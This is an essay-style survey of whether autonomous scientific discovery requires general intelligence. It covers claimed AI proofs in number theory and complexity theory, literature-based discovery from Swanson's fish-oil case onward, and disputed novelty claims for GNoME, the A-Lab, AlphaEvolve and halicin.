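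If no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above θ, the count of primes up to *x* differs from the standard estimate by at most roughly *x*^θ. Before October 2026 nobody had proved such a bound on the zeros for any θ below 1. One of the papers in OpenAI's release proved it for 7/8, a result known as the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. For example, about 5 × 10⁷⁷ of the numbers up to 10⁸⁰ are prime. The new result limits the error in the standard estimate of that count to around 10⁷⁰, and the full hypothesis would limit it to around 10⁴⁰.

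Alpöge, who had worked with an internal version of Claude, announced a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November. He published about 17 million lines of Lean code with no accompanying paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the code contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. The code also proves the matching statement for Dirichlet *L*-functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, .... Alpöge also had a prose version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages.

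Volunteers compiled the code, compared its final theorem with the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, and ran the proof through several independent checkers. A day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof met all four of Buzzard's criteria. Human checking is much slower. A rival proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, appeared as a 940-page draft on the same day. One expert had already been reading it for months, but people using AI models reported problems in it within about eight hours of its release.

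According to Maier's account of Alpöge's proof, mathematicians had already solved a version of the problem for curves over finite number systems. One of their techniques, Stepanov's method, limits how many solutions an equation can have. For example, a polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeated ones, so if it vanishes ten times over at every solution of the equation, there can be at most 100 solutions. Vanishing ten times over has no obvious equivalent for ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating it with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that convert functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another.

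No one can yet explain the whole proof, and Alpöge says he has not mastered large parts of it. The theorem is true even if, as some people argue, a proof nobody can read is not really a proof.

### Two proofs and their ideas

In March, Tao said that proving the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that had seemed unrelated (quoted in Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Two of the October results illustrate these possibilities.

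The main contribution of the quasi-Riemann proof, according to the paper, was to make two existing methods of comparison work together. Mathematicians had long expected that such a proof would need new concepts, but according to Quanta Magazine, it needed none. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose techniques appear in the proof, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas." The proof does contain a new sieve, a device for isolating primes or similar numbers.

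The other example is the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Suppose several variables each take a value from 0 to 6, and each rule fixes the difference between two of them, with 0 following 6. Choosing a value for one variable then determines the value of any other variable that shares a rule with it. If all the rules can hold at once, a computer can quickly find a solution by trying each value for one variable and following the rules. Finding a solution is much harder when nearly all the rules can hold at once, but not all. The conjecture states that, with enough possible values, distinguishing such a case from one where hardly any rules can hold at once is at least as hard as every problem in NP.

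Proving this requires a reduction that turns a problem already known to be hard into a set of such rules. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, called the AI's construction completely new.

These are two experts' judgements, and people may see more familiar ideas in the Unique Games proof after studying it for longer. A new construction is not necessarily a new concept, because mathematicians can build one entirely from the field's existing terms. It probably becomes a concept if they find uses for it elsewhere. Neither proof set up a new framework like the one Lavoisier gave chemistry.

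Still, the quasi-Riemann proof shows that experts can be wrong about which problems need new concepts, just as Hofstadter was wrong about chess. So the argument that machines can't make a discovery because it will need a new concept has two weaknesses. The discovery may not need one, and if it does, the Unique Games proof suggests that a machine can sometimes invent one.

It is too early to classify Alpöge's proof. Tao's first impression was that it used the full power of modern work in two large areas of number theory, but Claude's chain of theta lifts may turn out to be a substantial new idea.

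### What people contributed

In August, shortly before these results, Claude had proved a lesser result about the zeta function. Anthropic explained at the time that this was an unintended by-product of a request to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. According to the paper, Claude (2026), Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation. Sumner is a software engineer, not a number theorist, so he probably did not supply much of the mathematics.

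| Result | What people did | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's zeta result, August | Sumner posed the problem and guided the work; two mathematicians examined the result | Found the result and wrote the paper |
| OpenAI's ten results, August | Prepared the papers with the model's help | Found the solutions and formalised them |
| Most of OpenAI's October results | Posed the problems, usually in a single prompt | Found the proofs |
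| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis, October | Used a different procedure from the usual one | Found the proof |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Alpöge guided the work | Supplied the decisive idea and generated the Lean proof |

The human contribution is hardest to judge in the two most important cases. OpenAI said that the quasi-Riemann result did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took much more computation than the others. Alpöge's timeline for the full hypothesis runs from 6 October to 16 November, while Torres cites a Quanta report of months of repeated, expert-guided work. Alpöge's guidance may have been essential even though he did not understand the whole argument, much as a good supervisor can tell which of a student's attempts is worth continuing. Giving the same model to someone with no background in number theory, or leaving it to work alone,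 could test this.

On King's scale of autonomy, most of the October results are probably only at level 3, because people set the questions.

### How general the models were

All the main results of 2026 came from general-purpose models. OpenAI later sold Astra for all kinds of work, and it calls the model behind the October release an "internal frontier model" that it also tests on other sciences. The Riemann proof came from a version of Claude. Companies can automatically reward correct proofs during training, so these models may owe much of their skill to training in mathematics, but nobody built them only for mathematics.

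*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes Buckmaster on the September results: "This is a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment." The comparison holds insofar as machines now do something people had regarded as a high point of human thought. It fails for the necessity claim, because Deep Blue was a specialised system and Claude is not.

Not everyone would call these models generally intelligent, however. Williams suggests that a model able to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not be capable of much outside abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and might "struggle to plan a wedding." If such models are possible and lack general intelligence, then finding even the hardest proofs does not require it. Nate Soares's claim that good theorem proving is very close to full AGI would also look doubtful.

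There is also some reason to think that a specialised system could have found the same proofs. Everything known so far about the Riemann proof concerns mathematics, and a system that had never read about anything else would not obviously be at a disadvantage. AlphaProof and Aristotle, both built for mathematics, had already done well at the Olympiad. But an Olympiad problem needs only a few pages of argument from well-known principles, and no such system is known to have produced anything close to the results of late 2026. The best test would be to train a large model on only mathematics and Lean, with as much computation as Claude or Astra received. As with translation, companies have little reason to pay for this when their general-purpose models already work.

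### Choosing problems, posing conjectures and building theories

People posed every famous problem that AI solved in 2026. Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, Erdős asked about unit distances in 1946, and Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002. Claude's August result comes closest to an exception because nobody had specifically requested it, but the model was exploring a subject that Sumner had chosen.

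Posing a good conjecture is a different skill from proving one. A program can generate endless true statements, such as that 2*n* + 3 is odd for every whole number *n*, and Lean will confirm them all, but very few are worth knowing. The best conjectures often guide research in a subject for decades, as the Riemann hypothesis has, because so many other results depend on them.

Building a theory is even harder to test. Tao says that Alpöge's proof appears to draw on the Langlands program, which links number theory to other parts of mathematics and grew out of conjectures that Robert Langlands set out in a 1967 letter. The machine could use these ideas because generations of mathematicians had found the right definitions. The kernel can confirm that a definition is well formed but not that it is good, so its feedback can be used to train a model to find proofs but not good definitions.

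*If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) describes a widespread view among mathematicians that proofs were always a stand-in for their real aim of furthering human understanding. On this view, AI has overtaken people at the part of mathematics that is easiest to score.

Researchers could also test whether a model can choose good problems. They could ask it for conjectures in some field, use AI provers to remove the false and easy ones, and mix the remainder with conjectures from human specialists. Mathematicians who did not know the source of each conjecture could then decide which to work on. If the model's conjectures had led to as many useful results as the human ones after several years, that would be strong evidence that it could choose good problems. Repeating the experiment with a model trained only on mathematics would show whether this ability requires knowledge of anything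 else.

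## Literature-based discovery as a narrow method

The mathematical results of 2026 did not settle the necessity claim. Literature-based discovery tests it more directly, because the computer did very little in early versions. The method produces new hypotheses by connecting findings published in separate papers. It began in 1986, when Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease. In this condition, cold narrows the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes so much that blood almost stops flowing.

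### Fish oil and magnesium

Researchers call Swanson's approach the ABC method. A is a possible treatment, C is a disease, and B is something that connects them. Swanson's search, which *EpiphaNet* retraces, went roughly as follows:

1. He looked up papers on Raynaud's disease (C) and found a few reports that patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells (B).
2. He looked up papers on these properties of blood, leaving out titles that mentioned Raynaud's. Some reported that fish oil (A) made blood thinner and red cells more flexible.
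3. The papers on fish oil and those on Raynaud's did not cite each other, so probably nobody had published the connection.
4. He inferred that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients.

Such a chain only identifies a connection worth investigating. Swanson and Smalheiser stress in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1996) that it proves nothing. For example, fish oil might thin the blood too little to matter.

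*A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* reports that Swanson compared the titles by hand, so the 1986 case shows that the procedure is simple but is not an example of a machine carrying it out. He and Neil Smalheiser later wrote a program called Arrowsmith to help. The user chooses a disease, and the program suggests candidates for A. After the user picks one, the program lists the words that appear in titles on both subjects, ignoring about 5,000 uninformative ones. The user then reads the papers and decides whether any of the shared words point to a real connection.

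DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989), in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, compared fish oil with olive oil in 32 patients. They exposed the patients to cold and timed how long blood took to stop flowing in a finger. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31 minutes to 47 after six weeks. Only patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease benefited. Cold no longer stopped the blood flow in five of 11 such patients on fish oil, compared with one of nine on olive oil.

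Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, cited an early report of this trial as support for his method. The trial was small, so the support was modest. The researchers also had their own physiological reason for trying fish oil, and they reported their first results only about two years after Swanson's earlier paper, so doctors may have been about to test the idea anyway.

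Swanson's second case, from 1988, connected migraine with a lack of magnesium through eleven Bs. One was spreading depression, a wave of reduced electrical activity that crosses the surface of the brain. Magnesium can inhibit this wave, and other papers suggested that the wave plays a part in migraine attacks. By 1996, Swanson and Smalheiser could cite more than 12 research groups that had found low magnesium in migraine patients or improvement with supplements. However, they were assessing their own prediction and did not say how many studies had found no effect.

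Moreau (2023) notes in *Literature-based discovery* that Swanson had both Raynaud's and migraine, which gave him personal reasons for choosing the two questions. He chose them himself, without a program.

### Ranking the candidates

A computer can make Swanson's inference for every pair of terms at once. Suppose a grid *M* has a 1 wherever a paper links two different terms and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying *M* by itself as a matrix gives *M*², which shows how many terms are linked to both members of each pair. If fish oil and Raynaud's disease are both linked to blood viscosity, platelet clumping and blood vessel reactivity, and share no other links, their entry in *M*² is 3. Any pair with a 0 in *M* and a positive number in *M*² is a candidate.

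The simplest way to rank candidates is by this count. Henry and McInnes (2019), in *Indirect association and ranking hypotheses for literature based discovery*, compared seven measures and judged the count one of the two most suitable, although the results varied with the test. The other measure checks whether the shared terms, taken as a group, appear with C more often than chance would predict, which makes some allowance for terms that are common everywhere.

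Meaningless links are a constant problem. Preiss and Stevenson (2017), in *Quantifying and filtering knowledge generated by literature based discovery*, tried to reproduce Swanson's first case using relationships that a program had extracted from biomedical abstracts. One version of their system connected fish oil with Raynaud's disease, but only through "operating theatre" and "set of teeth". The program had missed the useful relationships, partly because its dictionary listed Raynaud's disease and Raynaud's phenomenon as separate conditions. A test that checked only for the pair would have counted this as a success.

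### Hiding the later papers

Researchers often test new systems on Swanson's own cases, but there are only a few and the answers are already known. The main alternative is to give a system only papers published before a certain year and count how many of its candidates appear in later papers.

Preiss and Stevenson gave their system papers published up to the end of 2005 and compared its output with relationships first reported from 2006 to 2015. With their best filter, it produced 131 million candidates, about 213,000 of which were reported in the later period. Those matches were 18% of the new relationships but only one in 615 candidates. Someone checking one candidate a minute without a break would need about 250 years. Some of the unmatched candidates may be true but undiscovered, or too obvious for anyone to publish.

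The later papers are also an unreliable way to check predictions. In many such tests, two terms count as a discovery as soon as they appear in the same record. Moreau points out that Ebola virus and professional burnout appear together in a record in Medline, the main database of biomedical papers.

A deeper flaw in the cut-off test is that its results depend on what people choose to study. *Exploring relation types for literature-based discovery* states the test's assumption that scientists will discover some of the hidden connections soon after it becomes possible to infer them. The test therefore counts a brilliant hypothesis as a mistake if nobody considers it for 50 years, and counts a hypothesis that three laboratories are already testing as a success.

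### Predicting thermoelectric materials

The best-known cut-off test outside medicine concerns thermoelectric materials, which turn differences in temperature into electricity. Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, trained a small neural network on 3.3 million abstracts. For each word, the network learned an embedding, a list of 200 numbers, by predicting which other words would appear nearby. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar embeddings. Although nobody taught the network any chemistry, its embeddings for the elements reflected their places in the periodic table.

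The researchers ranked materials by how closely their embeddings matched that of "thermoelectric", then excluded those that abstracts had already described as thermoelectric. One high-ranking candidate, CsAgGa₂Se₄, often appeared near words such as "chalcogenide" and "band gap", which also appear in papers on good thermoelectrics. This is essentially the ABC method with many Bs, each weighted differently.

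In the cut-off test, the researchers trained a separate version for each year from 2001 to 2018, using only abstracts published before that year. On average, scientists were eight times as likely to study one of the top 50 candidates as a thermoelectric within five years as they were to study a random material that nobody had yet tried for that use. They were only three times as likely when the comparison was with random materials that had a band gap, a property most thermoelectrics need. The version trained on abstracts from before 2009 ranked CuGaTe₂ among its top five, and nobody reported that it was an excellent thermoelectric until four years after that cut-off. Two others in that top five had still not been studied when the paper came out, and both contain toxic or expensive elements.

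Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, repeated this test with a system that also used each paper's list of authors. It ignored most of the text and traced paths between materials, properties and authors. The path between a property and a material is short if a scientist who studies the property has worked with the material, or has a co-author who has. Adding authors roughly doubled the precision of the predictions.

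The difference was larger for COVID-19. Clinical trials began within a year for 36–38% of the drugs that Sourati and Evans's methods selected, and for 10% of those selected from the text alone. A drug counted as a success if somebody started a trial, whether or not the drug worked. Sourati and Evans say that their models succeed by "predicting human predictions". They also ran the method in reverse, to look for promising connections that no scientist was well placed to notice. Such hypotheses might be the most valuable, but they would tend to do badly in a cut-off test.

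This weakens the eightfold figure but does not refute the 2019 study, because Tshitoyan and colleagues also ran a test that did not depend on researchers' attention. They looked up calculated power factors, which indicate how much electricity a material could generate. The top ten candidates averaged 40.8, compared with 11.5 for all the untried materials and 17.0 for known thermoelectrics. The calculations are a rough guide, since their rank correlation with laboratory measurements was only 31%, but they suggest that the network had learned something about the materials themselves.

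The network was narrow. *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* (2026) notes that such methods give each word a single embedding, whatever the context. The network therefore could not distinguish the two senses of "pen" in Bar-Hillel's example, let alone explain why CuGaTe₂ works.

### A drug that reached patients

In early 2020, the London company BenevolentAI searched for approved drugs that might treat COVID-19. It used a knowledge graph, a network of drugs, proteins, diseases and the known relationships between them. Smith, Oechsle and colleagues (2021) describe the process in *Expert-Augmented Computational Drug Repurposing Identified Baricitinib as a Treatment for COVID-19*. Programs first added about 40,000 relationships from recent papers on coronaviruses. The company's experts then asked which human proteins were most involved in the infection.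 They mapped the interactions among the resulting 556 proteins and revised the map several times as they learned more.

The experts wanted a drug that would calm the overactive immune response in severe COVID-19 and might also hinder the virus. The search led them to baricitinib, an arthritis drug that reduces inflammation. According to *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing*, they also predicted that it would block AAK1 and GAK, two enzymes that may help the virus enter cells. Laboratory experiments confirmed that it acts on both.

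Trials in patients had mixed but generally favourable results (*Efficacy and safety of baricitinib in hospitalized adults*). In one, patients recovered faster on baricitinib and the antiviral remdesivir than on remdesivir alone. Another, with 1,525 patients, missed its main goal of preventing the disease from getting worse, but fewer of the patients on baricitinib died. In the largest trial, 12% of patients on the drug died within 28 days, compared with 14% of the others (Abani, Abbas and colleagues, 2022, *Baricitinib in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)*). US regulators approved baricitinib for certain hospital patients in May 2022.

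So a hypothesis that people found with a specialised system probably saved lives. It is less clear that baricitinib also acts on the virus, which was the unusual part of the hypothesis. Steroids help in severe COVID-19 by reducing inflammation, and baricitinib might have helped just as much through that effect alone. People also chose the disease, decided what kind of drug to look for and kept redirecting the search, so the success does not refute the necessity claim.

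### Google's co-scientist and the stolen tails

Language models can do much more with a paper than count its words. Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, uses several agents built on Gemini to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Its most famous result concerns pieces of DNA that move between bacteria. These pieces make their own protein shells but need tails from phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, to enter a new cell.

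José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years working out why the same elements turn up in so many bacterial species. They had found, but not yet published, that the elements can use tails from different phages, which lets them enter different bacteria. They put the question to the co-scientist, and two days later its top hypothesis matched their answer.

New Scientist then pointed out that the team had published a paper in 2023 showing that the elements steal phage tails, and had given this paper to the system. When the paper came out, the researchers thought an element could take tails only from phages in the same cell. Penadés agreed that everything the system needed was already in print, though in separate places.

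The critics were right that the most surprising part was not new. The remaining inference looks very much like Swanson's method. The elements use phage tails (A to B), and the tail determines which bacteria a phage can enter (B to C), so an element that can use different tails could spread widely. The inference was still useful, and specialists had been slow to make it. But people had supplied the question and the key paper, and a single match is weak evidence of how often the system's top hypothesis is wrong.

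### Ten Erdős problems

In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems of Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website listing these problems, called this a dramatic misrepresentation. The site described a problem as open if Bloom did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers that he had missed.

Finding those papers was useful, since a solution may use different terms from the problem and never mention Erdős. But it involved even less discovery than the fish-oil case, because somebody had already published each of these solutions in full, while nobody had published Swanson's connection. The mistake was to skip Swanson's third step, checking whether anyone had already made the connection. Similar disputes have arisen over materials, algorithms and drugs.

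### Testing the language models

The cut-off test is harder to run on language models, because the later papers may be in a model's training data. Researchers have to use discoveries made after that data ends, which leaves little time for discoveries to appear. *BioDisco* (2025) reports a test of this kind on a system that generates biomedical hypotheses. The system used GPT-4.1, whose knowledge ended in June 2024, and the paper appeared 14 months later.

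*Continuous Knowledge Metabolism* (2026) lists representative systems and finds that their developers had the output judged by human reviewers, other AI agents, benchmarks or laboratory tests, rather than by what scientists went on to publish. It says this of all earlier systems, which overlooks BioDisco, but it seems right about most of them. Its own system tracks recent changes in a field and predicts which directions researchers will pursue. That makes the predictions easier to score, but it brings back the problem of rewarding a system for predicting what researchers were about to do anyway.

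Other evidence suggests that joining facts is what these models do best. Bisht and colleagues accept that language models can connect separate fields, much as Claude Shannon drew on probability theory and electrical engineering to found information theory. But in a 2025 study they cite, models in simulated research could extend known results in small steps but consistently missed anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis. They also cite a 2026 finding that leading models produce concepts that are less distantly related than the average for the more creative half of human participants, though a model could fall below that average and still do better than most people.

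### What is left for people

The ABC method counts against one argument that discovery requires general intelligence, namely that only a broad mind can connect distant fields. Arrowsmith could search eight million records without understanding any of them. A computer can easily cover many fields, and a program can find a connection between nutrition and blood circulation without being able to learn either subject.

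Choosing among the connections is much harder. Swanson and Smalheiser said that recognising a meaningful one takes "a high level of subject expertise". In their work on indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug, some studies of patients suggested that it protects against Alzheimer's disease, but an indirect connection suggested that it could make patients' thinking worse. Both effects were plausible, and counting shared terms could not settle which was stronger. Still, the expertise they describe is in medicine, and a specialised system might acquire it.

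An experiment has to settle whether the hypothesis is right, and its result may need an explanation that the original chain of reasoning cannot provide. Thick blood and stiff red cells gave Swanson a reason to expect fish oil to help, but they did not explain why it would help only patients without an underlying disease. Someone had to notice that difference and ask what caused it.

Swanson and Smalheiser thought the main obstacle to automating more of this work was interpreting the ordinary language in titles and abstracts. Language models have largely removed that obstacle, and they can also read full papers, weigh conflicting results and suggest experiments. But they are general-purpose, so their successes cannot show that a specialised system could do the same work.

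## Disputed novelty in materials, algorithms and drugs

In the disputes over GPT-5's Erdős solutions and Google's co-scientist, critics found some or all of the answer already in print. Critics have raised similar objections to AI discoveries in materials, algorithms and drugs. These arguments often run together four questions that can have different answers:

1. Is the result absent from earlier work?
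2. Does it differ in kind from what people already knew, or is it a small variation?
3. Does it hold up when other people check it?
4. Does it matter?

The sum of two random hundred-digit numbers almost certainly appears in no earlier work and is easy to check, but nobody needs it. An old substance can still turn out to be important. Chemists had known about magnesium diboride for decades before physicists found in 2001 that it was a superconductor.

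### GNoME's predicted crystals

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced GNoME, a set of neural networks that predict the energy of a crystal. A crystal counts as stable if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by separating into other substances. Suppose elements A and B form a known compound, AB, whose energy is 0.40 electronvolts per atom below that of the separate elements. A proposed crystal, A₃B, could break up into AB and leftover A, with half of the atoms in each. The energy of that mixture would average 0.20 electronvolts per atom below that of the separate elements, so A₃B is stable only if its energy is lower than the mixture's.

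*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways of producing candidate crystals. The first replaced some or all of the atoms of an element in a known crystal with another element, which gave more than a billion candidates. The second started from chemical formulas alone and tried 100 random arrangements of atoms for each promising formula. The researchers used the networks to discard candidates that seemed unstable, calculated the energies of the rest with density functional theory, a standard approximation from quantum mechanics, and trained the networks on the results before the next round. After six rounds, more than 80% of the structures selected by the first method were stable according to these calculations, up from less than 6%.

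GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with those in earlier databases. When the researchers also compared the new structures with one another, 381,000 remained stable. Merchant and colleagues described this as an "order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity". Other scientists had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals. This is good evidence that some of the predictions are right, but 736 is only about 0.2% of the 381,000, and chemists may have made the easiest ones first.

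Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, found "scant evidence" of predictions that were at once new, believable and useful. They matched each of ten randomly drawn entries to a known structure, usually one with different elements and higher symmetry.

Their most serious objection concerns elements that GNoME assigns to separate positions in a crystal. In the predicted crystal TbSmSeO₂, these are terbium and samarium. They have the same charge and are almost the same size, so in a real crystal they would almost certainly share positions at random. The calculations don't show this because they assume a temperature of absolute zero, while chemists make most such crystals at high temperatures, which favour mixing. A random mixture would be a variation on a structure that chemists already knew.

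The problem seems to be widespread. Keeping similar elements apart lowers a crystal's symmetry. The four most common symmetry types in GNoME's database, which cover about 34% of the entries, all lack a centre of symmetry. Among the 24 most common types in known crystals, only one lacks a centre of symmetry, and it covers 1% of known crystals.

Cheetham and Seshadri also questioned the usefulness of 18,138 entries that contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements available only in minute quantities. The complaint is fair, but those entries make up less than 5% of the database.

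Google DeepMind told 404 Media that it stood by all its claims and had deliberately put different elements into known structures. A known structure with new elements can be a new compound with useful properties, so this response addresses part of the criticism, but not the objection about mixing, which implies that many of the predicted crystals would never form.

Experiments on similar predictions support the critics. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tried to make 34 compounds that three other databases listed as stable or nearly so. Only eight formed the predicted structure or another ordered one, and three of those eight were already in the literature. Ten others formed structures in which elements that should have been separate were, or might have been, mixed. By a strict standard, the researchers made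 three new compounds.

Di Gianluca and colleagues also found criteria for choosing better targets. Eleven of the 34 targets had a low predicted chance of mixing, were clearly stable in one of the databases and passed a test of whether vibrations would pull the structure apart. Eight of these eleven formed, and none of the other 23 did. The criteria came from the same 34 results, so they still need to be tested on new targets. If they hold up, much of what the databases lack is knowledge of chemistry, which a specialised system can have. For example, a neural network that takes only a chemical formula as input predicted the chance of mixing.

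### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory was designed to make predicted compounds automatically. Its robots mix and heat powders, then record how the product scatters X-rays. A program identifies the product from the X-ray pattern and changes the recipe if the attempt failed. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database, and the researchers had checked them against DeepMind's database.

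Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that none of the compounds was new. They found four kinds of error among the 36 products that the A-Lab's researchers had classed as full successes, and some products were affected by more than one.

| Error | Products affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| No evidence that the elements were separate, as predicted | 24 |
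| The proposed structure fitted the X-ray pattern very badly | 18 |
| The structure used in the analysis was not the predicted one | 8 |
| Correctly identified, but already reported | 3 |

One of the A-Lab's reported products was Mg₃NiO₄. In the predicted crystal, magnesium and nickel have separate positions, which would produce an extra peak in the X-ray pattern at about 21 degrees, but the peak was missing. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide also mix in any proportion, and the length of the crystal's repeating unit changes steadily with the mixture, from 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 in pure nickel oxide. A random mixture with three magnesium atoms to each nickel should therefore measure about 4.203 ångströms (0.75 × 4.214 + 0.25 × 4.172), and the A-Lab's product measured the same. The A-Lab had almost certainly made this mixture, which chemists had studied for many years.

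Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone who claims to have found a new material must check whether known substances could explain the same evidence. The A-Lab's analysis was mainly a search for signs of the predicted compound. A careful chemist would have tried harder to prove the prediction wrong. But such checks seem to be a matter of procedure, and engineers could build them into a specialised program.

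Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, replied in December 2023 that a person could certainly analyse the samples better. According to Chemistry World (2024), he said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, not what a human could do outside it. This is a reasonable defence of the A-Lab as a demonstration of automation, but it does not support the claim that the compounds were new.

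More than two years later, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) published *Author Correction*, which explained that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because it had mistakenly been included in the training data. After re-analysing the other 40 by hand, they confirmed 36 and called four inconclusive, so the official count is now 36 of 57 targets.

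The correction did not end the disagreement. Di Gianluca and colleagues point out that the count of 36 includes versions of a target in which some of the elements are mixed, which they would not count as successes. Leeman and colleagues would call many of these products known compounds. So the two sides could agree about what was in a crucible and still disagree about whether the A-Lab had succeeded. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) concludes that the record supports automated synthesis, which is a more modest and much safer claim than discovery.

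The A-Lab is still running. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that by mid-2026 it was working about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but people set the direction of its research and decided what to test next.

### AlphaEvolve and one multiplication fewer

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves computer programs by trial and error. It keeps a collection of programs, each encoding a possible solution to a problem. A language model rewrites some of the better ones, and an evaluator runs and scores the new versions. The best programs go back into the collection, along with enough different ones to keep the search from settling too early. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection. People supply the instructions, a first program and the evaluator, as *Adapting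 AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, so they decide what counts as better.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices (grids of numbers). The usual method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4-by-4 matrix can be divided into four 2-by-2 blocks, and using his method both on the blocks and within them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes it as the first improvement on 49 for general number systems since Strassen.

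Critics replied that people had matched or beaten 48 long before. Shmuel Winograd's method of 1968 also takes 48, and Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46 in 1970. Winograd's method relies on the identity

*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ = (*a*₁ + *b*₂)(*a*₂ + *b*₁) − *a*₁*a*₂ − *b*₁*b*₂.

The right-hand side has three multiplications instead of two, but *a*₁*a*₂ is the same for a whole row of the answer and *b*₁*b*₂ is the same for a whole column. Each of the 16 entries needs two new products, which makes 32. The row products and column products add eight each.

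However, the identity holds only if *a*₂*b*₂ = *b*₂*a*₂, which is true of numbers but not of matrices in general, so Winograd's method does not work on blocks. AlphaEvolve's method does, so it can be applied recursively to larger matrices, as Strassen's can, and the reduction in multiplications grows with each level. For matrices with about a million rows, ten levels of recursion with the 48-multiplication method take about 19% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method.

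AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, found a method with 47 multiplications in 2022, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Within weeks of AlphaEvolve's announcement, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the need for complex numbers.

| Method | Multiplications | Works on blocks? | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
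| Strassen's, used twice (1969) | 49 | Yes | None |
| Winograd's (1968) | 48 | No | None |
| Waksman's (1970) | 46 | No | Must be able to divide by 2 |
| AlphaTensor's (2022) | 47 | Yes | Only where 1 + 1 = 0 |
| AlphaEvolve's (2025) | 48 | Yes | Uses complex numbers |
| The June 2025 version | 48 | Yes | Must be able to divide by 2 |

The claim about AlphaEvolve was therefore correct under its stated conditions, but misleading when they were left out. The result has little practical importance, partly because mathematicians already had methods that are faster in theory for enormous matrices, though too cumbersome to use. In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* reported a further result, a better limit on how quickly the work must grow as matrices get larger. AlphaEvolve repeatedly rewrote a program that took about five hours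 to run and output a limit. The researchers then confirmed the final limit with exact fractions to rule out rounding errors.

AlphaTensor is more relevant than AlphaEvolve to the claim that autonomous discovery requires general intelligence, because AlphaEvolve relies on a general-purpose model. AlphaTensor was a specialised system related to AlphaZero, and it found a previously unknown method, although people had set the problem.

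### Halicin, rentosertib and ripasudil

In 2020 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced that a neural network had helped them find an antibiotic candidate, halicin. They had tested whether each of about 2,300 molecules stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing, and trained the network on the results. The network then ranked about 6,000 existing drugs and drug candidates. Halicin ranked highly. It killed several drug-resistant bacteria in the laboratory and treated infections in mice.

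Researchers had already investigated halicin as a treatment for diabetes when a specialised network picked it out as a possible antibiotic. People had chosen the network's goal and the molecules it searched. The discovery was a use for a known molecule that earlier researchers had missed. Part of halicin's structure resembles metronidazole, an older antibiotic, but halicin seems to work differently from most antibiotics, by disrupting the flow of protons across the bacterium's membrane. Six years later, it is not an approved antibiotic and does not appear to have reached trials in people.

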